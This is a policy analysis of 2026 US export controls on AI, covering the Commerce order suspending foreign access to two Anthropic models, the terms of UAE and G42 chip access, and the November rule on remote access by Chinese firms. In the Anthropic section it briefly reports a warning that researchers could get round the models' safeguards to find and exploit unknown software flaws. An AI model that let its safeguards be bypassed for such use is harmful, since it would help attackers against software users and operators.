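BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. The repeal removed 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule attached to it. A company that trains a model in the Gulf no longer needs an American licence to move the weights merely because the chips were made with American technology.

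### The order to Anthropic

The weights control had not been repealed, but was not being enforced, when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. At 5:21 pm Washington time on June 12, the company received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive did not give details of the security concern. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards. Users could then have used the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

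Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not require it to cut off. It left its other models running. Businesses that had built the two models into their work lost access to them in the middle of tasks.

On June 26 a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, the more widely used of the two. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Compliance Week, and Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 on July 1 with tighter safeguards. Commerce does not appear to have given up its claim that it could issue another such order.

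### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, by which BIS tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. BIS can send one without publishing a rule or asking for comments. Commerce based the letter on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

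Mayer Brown finds both grounds novel. The law defines controlled "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one. Commerce also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies had relied on those opinions since. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked it. The order also applied equally to Canadians and Russians, although the military intelligence rule names specific countries.

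The firm accepts that the security concern had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. It also offers a narrower reading, in which Commerce wanted to control only the dangerous output of these two models and not to claim authority over AI models in general. Nobody outside the government can tell which reading is right, because Commerce published no criteria.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to annul the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the statute. The controls ended so quickly that a court may never decide whether it did.

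The Diffusion Rule would have been a poor substitute even if Commerce had been willing to enforce it. It restricted the movement of weights but deliberately left internet access unrestricted. The June order, by contrast, targeted people who used the models on Anthropic's own service without ever receiving the weights.

### An American company's model and a model kept abroad

Commerce secured Anthropic's compliance within hours, even with a legally doubtful letter, because it faced none of the obstacles to enforcing the Diffusion Rule abroad. Anthropic had announced the models publicly, so Commerce did not have to detect them. Anthropic also controlled the service through which customers reached the models, and it could not ignore a federal order without risking penalties at home.

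Commerce may not always need an order to limit access to a model. On the same day as the second letter, another developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. An executive order of June 2 had set up only a voluntary system, in which developers could give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before release. After the Anthropic order, a company might reasonably have doubted that the system was fully voluntary.

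If a Gulf company had trained the same models on its own cluster and kept the weights there, Commerce could have sent the same letter, but it would have had much less effect. The company's customers would have kept their access unless the host government intervened. An American operator could have shut down the cluster, but it could not have disabled any copy of the weights that the company held elsewhere.

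Such an order can restrict an American company's model no matter who owns the building where it runs. If OpenAI received one, it would have to cut off foreign users of its models at Stargate UAE, even though the chips are in Abu Dhabi and probably belong to G42. An Emirati ministry that owned every machine its services run on could still lose access to the model overnight. It would be safer with its own model weights, stored on machines that an Emirati company operates.

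The order gave foreign governments a reason to want models that Washington could not cut off. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They compare this to satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington might deny GPS in a crisis helped persuade Europe, Russia and China to pay for their own systems. Because most countries cannot train a frontier model every year, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states run models on their own machines and keep open-weight models in reserve.

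CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban sent European and Asian customers looking for steadier suppliers, and that Chinese open-weight models benefited. This is plausible, but the ban lasted only 18 days, and CEPA would need sales figures from before and after it to support the claim. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading at all. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the government has to improvise with export controls because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law (CFR).

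Officials may have accepted some of this. In August 2026 the White House finished its voluntary review system for new models, which leaves out open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. A Gulf government can therefore still download a model that no American order can switch off. But the best open-weight model in the July tests was well behind the closed American ones, which matters if the government wants it for cyber defence. China could also stop its companies from publishing the next generation of open-weight models, though it could not recall the copies already downloaded.

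## The terms of American chip access for the UAE

A Gulf government can download an open-weight model, but it still needs chips to run it. EnterpriseAM points out that almost all of the UAE's access to advanced chips depends on Nvidia. The United States used this dependence to make G42 drop its Chinese suppliers, and later to get security promises and investment from the Emirati state. In return, a July 2026 rule lets a short list of buyers in the UAE import advanced chips without a licence. G42's place on the list expires on April 6, 2027.

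### How G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers

BIS has required licences for advanced chips going to the UAE since October 2023. Its first chip controls, a year earlier, mainly targeted China. BIS then saw Chinese companies getting restricted goods through third countries, so it extended the controls to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and others, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

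G42 was an awkward customer at the time because it used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. June Park, the political economist in Singapore, told EnterpriseAM that G42 had since divested from Huawei and "Binance". "Binance" is probably a slip for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, because G42's investment arm sold its ByteDance shares around the start of 2024. Park also notes that Emirati state funds such as Mubadala still invest in China.

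Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, which they worked out with the US and UAE governments but have not published. Reuters reported that if G42 broke the terms, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London without having to sue in an Emirati court.

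This made a private company responsible for part of American export policy. Microsoft can watch G42 more closely than BIS can, but it is also G42's shareholder and supplier, so it would lose money by accusing G42 of a breach. A fine would also not recover technology that had already reached China.

### The 2025 framework and the licence that followed

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a broader framework for cooperation on AI, along with the Abu Dhabi campus and the UAE's promises on security and preventing chip diversion. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country. Neither government seems to have published the quota.

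Mohammed Soliman estimates that half a million chips would fill about one gigawatt, so the full quota could equip the 5 GW campus in five years. G42's share would be 100,000 a year, which matches the export agreements that Epoch AI cites for Stargate UAE.

In November 2025, G42 received a licence for up to 35,000 chips, about a third of one year's share under the reported quota. That was enough for between a third and half of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) records no revocation date for the licence. American companies with data centers in the UAE also needed licences, and a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times describes the process as laborious and frequently delayed. The framework was therefore a political promise, and BIS still decided on each batch of chips.

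### Who can import chips without a licence

On July 10, 2026, BIS changed the UAE's country groups through a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles, to group A:5, which includes close American partners. Exporters can now use more licence exceptions for the UAE. Before the change, for example, a company could not use the temporary-export exception to show a missile-related drone at an Emirati trade fair.

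Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, but made an exception for transactions in which the final recipient and all end users are on a published list. BIS did this because it enforces its chip licensing mainly by country group, so simply removing the UAE from D:4 would have freed nearly every buyer in the country from the requirement. Some newspapers wrongly reported that the UAE as a whole could now buy these chips freely.

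| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud business | Not needed | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | — |
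| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | Needed | — |

The condition about end users stops a listed company from importing chips for an unlisted one. If G42 ordered 10,000 chips and passed 1,000 to the state oil company, the exception would not cover the order. A business that only rents computing time probably does not count as an end user for this purpose, since otherwise Microsoft could hardly run a public cloud in the UAE on chips it imported under the exception. The list does not name Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds the campus, but that should not matter as long as Khazna provides the building and another company receives the chips.

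Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments normally help review export licences, but the rule gives them no role in these decisions. The White House therefore probably has more influence over who joins the list than over an ordinary licence.

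BIS expects the rule to cut licence applications by about 50 a year, saving $950 in paperwork costs. Industry analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the extra chip access could be worth billions of dollars.

The approval for G42 and Core42 is also narrower than the one for the American companies. The eight companies can use a broad exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to import other sensitive equipment, such as thermal cameras to guard their data centers. G42 can't use this exception, so it may need a licence for such cameras even though it can buy Nvidia's best chips without one.

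### The April 2027 deadline

According to the introduction to the July rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Under the regulation itself, which does not contain this test, their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Even if G42 moved its headquarters to Texas before then, it would still need BIS to act, or it would have to qualify as the subsidiary of a listed American company.

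BIS did not define "US company". Park told EnterpriseAM that the term could mean a headquarters in the United States, an American parent or a change of shareholders. Emirati officials have indicated mostly American ownership, but that might not be enough, because American chip rules usually depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. G42 could have mostly American shareholders and still have its headquarters in Abu Dhabi and take direction from Sheikh Tahnoun.

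A genuine move would let Washington give G42 orders as an American company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, instead of relying mainly on its control over the chips G42 still wants to buy. Abu Dhabi would therefore give up part of the independence it is paying for. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the current status rather than restructure, and thinks the ambiguity will last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk". That seems right, since BIS can extend the approval with a short notice and neither side gains much from a public argument over what makes a company American.

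The deadline matters most for the later parts of Stargate UAE. The first 200 MW should have its chips by April, but most of the chips for the other 800 MW will probably arrive afterwards. If G42's approval lapsed, OpenAI or Oracle could import chips for their own use, because their approvals have no end date. G42 would then own less of the cluster, and the part it still owned would need licences.

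### Whether the November 2026 rule added a requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated the UAE's status in its November 2026 rule on remote access, and lawyers disagree about what changed. Holland & Knight describes the UAE licence requirement as new. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as the countries that gained a requirement, but not the UAE. BIS's summary at the start of the rule does the same.

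In the July text, BIS wrote that it would "continue enforcing" the requirement for advanced chips sent to the UAE, except for listed buyers. The requirement is therefore older than the November rule, and in substance it goes back to October 2023.

Holland & Knight's description still has a basis in how BIS drafted the two rules. In July the regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS did not enforce it for most countries but could rely on it for the UAE without new wording. It had to add the UAE by name only for a class of less powerful chips. When BIS repealed the worldwide requirement in November, it had to state the UAE's obligation for the most powerful chips separately to keep it in force. Companies in the UAE needed licences both before and after the repeal.

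The November rule may even have made licences easier to get. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will review applications for the UAE with a presumption of approval. The July rule had limited favorable review to MGX. The change also makes the April deadline much less threatening, because if G42 lost its place on the list, it would have to apply for licences that BIS expects to grant.

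An American company outside the list of eight, such as Anthropic, can receive chips in Malaysia or Brazil without this type of licence if its supplier files monthly reports. It needs a licence to receive them in the UAE, even though the UAE is a closer American partner.

### What the terms can compel after delivery

The published rules still apply once the chips are in Abu Dhabi. The licence requirement covers transfers within the UAE, so G42 cannot freely sell used chips to an unlisted Emirati company. Listed companies also remain subject to separate American bans on certain uses and users, such as missile programmes and companies on the Entity List. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that since November these bans have included the limit on computing for Chinese companies, which also covers installed chips.

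The July rule is weaker on reporting and audits because it does not require listed buyers to send BIS regular reports on their chips or to open their data centers to inspectors. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities to stop smuggling through one of the world's busiest trading hubs.

BIS probably attached stricter conditions to the November 2025 licence but has not published any. According to Morgan Lewis, some Emirati companies built compliance systems to meet the demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion that the United States attached to earlier approvals. The firm expects these systems to influence what the US government requires of others.

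But those conditions probably lapsed for G42 in July 2026, when it stopped needing licences. G42 may still be bound by other promises to the US government or to Microsoft, but outsiders cannot check. If it needs licences again after April, BIS can attach conditions to each new batch of chips. Letting the approval lapse could therefore give Washington more control over G42's new chips than renewing it would.

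The main threat is to refuse further chips, and BIS can do so quickly. The July rule took effect on the day BIS released it, because the export control law exempts such rules from the usual notice and public comment. BIS could reverse the UAE's status just as fast. It can also write to a single supplier to require a licence for particular shipments. The UAE's standing status therefore offers less protection than it appears to, although reversing it would be a public break with a military partner.

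In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that governments tolerating evasion could face consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a downgrade in their export control status. In the Gulf, a downgrade would hurt the UAE most, since neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar has a comparable status to lose.

American control over spare parts and software works more slowly. The licence requirement covers replacement chips and certain software and technical information for them. If G42 lost its approval, Nvidia might need a licence to replace a failed processor. If the chips had been diverted illegally, American rules would also forbid anyone who knew this from servicing them. Without repairs, a cluster would gradually lose capacity but could keep running for a long time.

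None of these terms lets the US government switch off a cluster remotely. Its influence depends on how much the UAE still wants to buy, which is a lot for now because the first 200 MW is only 4% of the planned campus. That influence will shrink if the campus fills up, then partly return when the chips become outdated and G42 needs new ones.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The UAE made a further promise on November 15, 2026, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore and South Korea. The declaration came out of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supplies needed for AI, which the UAE had joined in January.

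The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration agreed to protect technologies whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military, intelligence or economic advantage, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). They also agreed to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers and to set up working groups on security, supply chains and AI adoption. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

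Neither account mentions inspections or penalties, and signing does not appear to have given any signatory easier access to chips. Singapore signed, and at almost the same time BIS added it to the countries that need licences because of a higher risk of diversion. The declaration mostly repeats what the UAE had already promised in 2025. It might help American officials embarrass a partner that ignores smuggling, but the export rules give them better tools for that.

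### The case for the deal

The Trump administration presents the July rule mainly as a reward for an ally. The Federal Register notice cites the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its status as a Major Defense Partner and its investments in the United States, which BIS values at more than $1 trillion. The UAE at first lobbied against the war, according to the Wall Street Journal report, but joined the fighting after Iran's drones hit it hard.

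Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in Hindustan Times that the UAE's wartime help with Iran did not necessarily show "the capability to keep a data center secure". BIS replies that the UAE has become a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade, but offers no figures to support this.

There is better evidence that the deal keeps Chinese suppliers out of the largest Emirati projects. G42 dropped Huawei, and American companies now supply most of the hardware and software in its flagship cluster. Soliman sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the big American cloud companies and the Gulf. Once G42 has built its data halls, trained its staff and set up its software around Nvidia, switching to Huawei would be slow and expensive. But if OpenAI serves customers across the region from Abu Dhabi, cutting off the UAE would hurt OpenAI too, which makes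 the American threat to do so less believable.

The National quotes Chiara Spina of the business school Insead, who thinks closer scrutiny of American chips could even help the UAE compete by offering extremely safe data centers. The UAE would have to prove how safe they are, which is hard to do while the conditions of chip access are unpublished.

### The case against it

Critics worry most about diversion. The UAE is a trading hub with easy connections to China, Iran and Russia, and BIS has continued to find companies there that it considers a threat. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added two entities in the UAE and 23 in China. The two UAE listings do not show that anyone smuggled AI chips through the country, and they are not evidence about G42.

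Large-scale smuggling out of Stargate UAE would also be difficult, because the racks weigh more than a tonne each and Oracle and OpenAI would notice if theirs went missing. Hidden customers are a likelier problem, since a Chinese company could use the chips remotely. Smaller Emirati buyers are also a likelier problem, though they still need licences.

A second objection is that the United States is placing valuable computing capacity under the authority of a state with unelected rulers who cannot be voted out. Sheikh Tahnoun's position makes this worse because he controls G42, the company that receives the chips, and as national security adviser he also helps oversee the state that promised to prevent their diversion. If American officials suspected G42 of diverting chips, they would need help from a government in which he is one of the most powerful people.

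Supporters can reply that American companies would receive four-fifths of the chips under the reported quota, and that most of the world's AI computing remains in the United States. These points ease concern about losing a single campus, but less so about pressure on the companies, because the Emirati government controls their power supply and permits, and Emirati funds are among the investors in OpenAI and Anthropic.

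The most damaging objection concerns the $500 million purchase of a stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Sheikh Tahnoun and the other investors struck the deal four days before Trump's second inauguration, with the Abu Dhabi company Aryam Investment 1 as the buyer. Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale in his financial disclosures, one of the largest parts of his 2025 income. Four months after the deal, his administration agreed to the framework that promised the UAE chips, and in July 2026 it exempted Tahnoun's company from licensing requirements.

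At a House hearing that month, the Democratic congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it looked like a possible illegal pay-to-play scheme. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or with World Liberty's executives. He called the agreement one of the administration's most significant achievements. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

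No public evidence shows that the payment secured the chips. The UAE had lobbied for them since the Biden administration, and the war plausibly explains the timing of the July rule. But Kessler's answer covers only his own conversations, and the president still had a conflict of interest because he personally gained from a deal with a foreign official whose company needed his administration's approval. Because the chip terms are unpublished, nobody outside the two governments can judge whether they favor G42 over a similar company without such ties.

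Before the midterm elections, Democrats said they would investigate the deal if they won Congress, and they take control in January 2027. BIS will then have about three months to decide what to do about G42's approval, probably during a congressional inquiry. Soliman still finds a complete reversal hard to imagine. Congress is more likely to demand to see the conditions, which might be the first time anyone outside the two governments and the companies learns what G42 has agreed to.

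## Chinese companies renting chips abroad and the US remote-access rule of November 2026

The UAE's list of approved buyers determines who can receive chips there, but a Chinese company that rents computing in Abu Dhabi doesn't receive any chips. For about three years, it was unclear whether American law stopped such a company from training a model on restricted chips in a third country, and several Chinese companies reportedly trained models this way in Southeast Asia. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a licence when a foreign data center gives Chinese and certain other companies access to more than about 750 H100s. That limit is low, but it will be hard to enforce because BIS mostly has to rely on data centers and their suppliers to identify the customers.

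### How renting escaped the chip controls

In October 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. This stopped a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary from buying the chips, but did not expressly stop a Malaysian company from buying them and renting them to the Chinese company.

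Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of the most advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally. But Chinese companies had less need to smuggle chips when they could send their data to Malaysia, rent a cluster there for a few months and download the trained model weights, apparently legally.

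The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at first did little about Chinese companies renting chips abroad. In May 2025 it told exporters to look more closely at data centers of more than 10 MW, enough power for roughly 7,000 H100s. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales of H200s and similar chips to China, but kept a presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that wanted them elsewhere. A Chinese company was therefore more likely to get a license for these chips in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, where it could apparently rent them without a license.

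### The known cases in Southeast Asia

According to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to train AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in local data centers, and planned to take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story. If the data and the model weights both travelled by air, anyone monitoring the data centers' network traffic to China would have seen very little.

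Larger companies seem to have rented more chips. In a letter of November 15, 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Another site, called A201, is due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. The New York Times expects it to serve a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

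Nearly all of this comes from press reports, and none establishes which models the companies trained or how much computing they used. But Chinese companies almost certainly do rent chips abroad. BIS gave data centers that already serve such customers time to apply for licences, which would have been unnecessary if there were none.

Renting may also be a bigger channel than smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. One rental company, Megaspeed, reportedly imported more than 300 times that value. The comparison understates smuggling, because C4ADS counted only the shipments it found, and American prosecutors have alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

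### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, which set up a unit in Singapore in 2023. Trade records show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary quickly acquired nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's best products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that was already under US sanctions for supplying China's military. The chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China. Thairath Online names Alibaba as a key client.

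Bloomberg later put Megaspeed's imports at 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips, but Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed's data centers saw only a few thousand of them, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's report. The rest may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

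Much of the coverage conflates two accusations. Sending the chips to China without a licence would clearly have been illegal, but renting them to Alibaba in Malaysia was "not necessarily illegal", according to the Times. It could be illegal if Megaspeed had acted on behalf of a Chinese company.

Officials have released few details about the Megaspeed investigation. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. As Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out, the two departments have not announced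 any charges against Megaspeed or named the rules it may have broken.

RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban. McGuire also asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. RedState is a partisan outlet, but Bloomberg's customs figures fit with McGuire's account because they include a batch of Blackwell chips that arrived in November 2025. However, Megaspeed could have ordered those chips before the ban or bought them from a reseller.

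Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, more than two years after Nvidia's sales to it began to grow and 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted the listing "for months, but Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. By then the case had become a scandal, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over extramarital affairs. One was reportedly with Alice Huang, who American intelligence agencies reportedly believe was a Chinese asset. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not concluded whether she was. China denies that she was, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

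A listing is an administrative decision and doesn't require proof of a crime. So far no court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips or rented them out illegally.

### What requires a licence now

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to have one. It adds section 744.24 to the EAR, under which a supplier needs a licence if four things are true:

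- The goods are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
- They are going to a data center outside the United States.
- That data center gives, or will give, access to more than 12 million TPP of computing "to or for" companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The supplier knows this, or is aware that it is highly probable.

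No licence exceptions apply, and BIS decides applications case by case. Group D:5 contains China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries, including Iraq and Lebanon.

National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. Renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia to a Chinese company would therefore not require a licence under section 744.24, but renting it 1,000 in Malaysia would. However, the US government can give orders to an operator in Virginia.

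#### Intermediaries and linked sites

The words "to or for" extend the rule to companies that train models on behalf of others. For example, a Singaporean startup might rent 5,000 chips in Riyadh to build a model for a company in Shenzhen. Although no Chinese company logs in to the cluster, the supplier still needs a licence for new chips if it has reason to know about the arrangement. Holland & Knight reads the rule as also covering a customer that takes part in training a model for a D:5 company or provides a model to one.

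BIS counts "linked data centers" as one when they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, even if the only link is digital. Splitting work between such buildings therefore does not avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

#### Finding out who the customers are

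A chip supplier now has to check the tenants of the data center it supplies. BIS expects it to obtain the results of the data center's own checks, including whether people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any of the tenants. BIS says it wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs (Megaspeed began as a spin-off).

If a data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping the chips. A data center that refuses to answer could therefore fail to get its chips even if it has no Chinese customers.

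A supplier that sells without a licence must tell the buyer that switching to prohibited customers later would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This notice makes it harder for the buyer to claim that it didn't know about the rule.

#### Chips already installed

Section 744.24 also applies to chips installed years ago. If a data center starts providing more than 12 million TPP to D:5 companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. Whoever owns or runs the machines then needs a licence, whether or not they took part in the original import.

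Data centers that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. After that they face "future export restrictions". It is unclear what a data center should do if it applies in time but BIS has not answered by the deadline. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The phrase "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS sees refusing new chips as its main threat.

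#### Recommender systems

Data centers need no licence to provide computing solely for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the supplier files a report with BIS. ByteDance could presumably use the exemption for the software that picks videos on TikTok, but not for a chatbot, because systems that generate new content do not qualify.

The part of the rule on recommendation systems is probably the easiest to abuse. The definition requires a system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, but a large recommender runs on the same chips as a language model. BIS would need to know what the chips were computing to catch a tenant that also used them to train a language model.

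### The five countries that now need licences

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of user or purpose. This part of the rule targets smuggling as much as renting. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that a company behind Thailand's national AI effort was suspected of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, with Alibaba among the final customers.

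In reviewing each application, BIS will consider American security interests, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS, according to National Law Review (2026). A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence under this part, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the chip model, quantity, destination and end users.

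The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries where these chips now require a licence, including the Gulf states, where they already did. Section 744.24 also applies, so a licence for chips in Malaysia does not by itself permit a data center to rent them to Alibaba.

### What 750 chips can do

The threshold is small in hardware terms. The number of units depends on the model, because newer chips have a higher TPP:

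| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2.59 million | 5 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3.89 million | 4 |

Stargate UAE is getting GB300 systems, so a Chinese tenant there could use up to three racks without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

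With H100s, the amount of training this permits works out as follows:

1. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 750 of them do 750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17.
2. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the chips perform roughly 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time.
3. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, they need about 33 million seconds, or 386 days.

The first phase of Stargate UAE should have 253,000 H100-equivalents, about 337 times as many. At the same utilisation, it would do the 90 days' work in six and a half hours and reach 10^25 FLOP in just over a day.

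The threshold therefore keeps Chinese companies from renting anything close to a frontier cluster without a licence, but they can still do useful work below it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on a chip similar to the H100. A tenant with 750 chips could match that total in about five months. V3 is far behind today's best models, but a company can also use 750 chips to refine an existing model or serve one to many customers.

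BIS limits how much computing a data center can provide at once, but not for how long. A tenant could stay just below the threshold for years. But AI developers usually can't wait years for a model, because one that takes a year to train may be obsolete when it is finished.

### Could BIS enforce it?

A Chinese company that wanted more than 750 chips without a licence would probably start with a shell company. It could rent the capacity through a firm registered in Dubai, with a Singaporean director and a friendly investor holding the shares. This would still be illegal because the rule covers indirect control, but the data center's operator would have to discover it, and company registers often don't show who really controls a firm. American agencies spent months investigating Megaspeed, which had billions of dollars of imports and a public link to a Chinese parent, and a new tenant with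 2,000 chips would attract much less attention.

Many small contracts would be less useful for training. If one data center has ten Chinese tenants with 200 H100s each, it appears to exceed the limit, because BIS counts the computing that all such companies receive there. The tenants could instead rent just under 750 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, which would give them nearly 7,500 H100s, but in separate places. Connecting the sites well enough to train one model would arguably make them linked data centers. Running a finished model or generating training data needs no such links, so the limit is easier to avoid for these uses.

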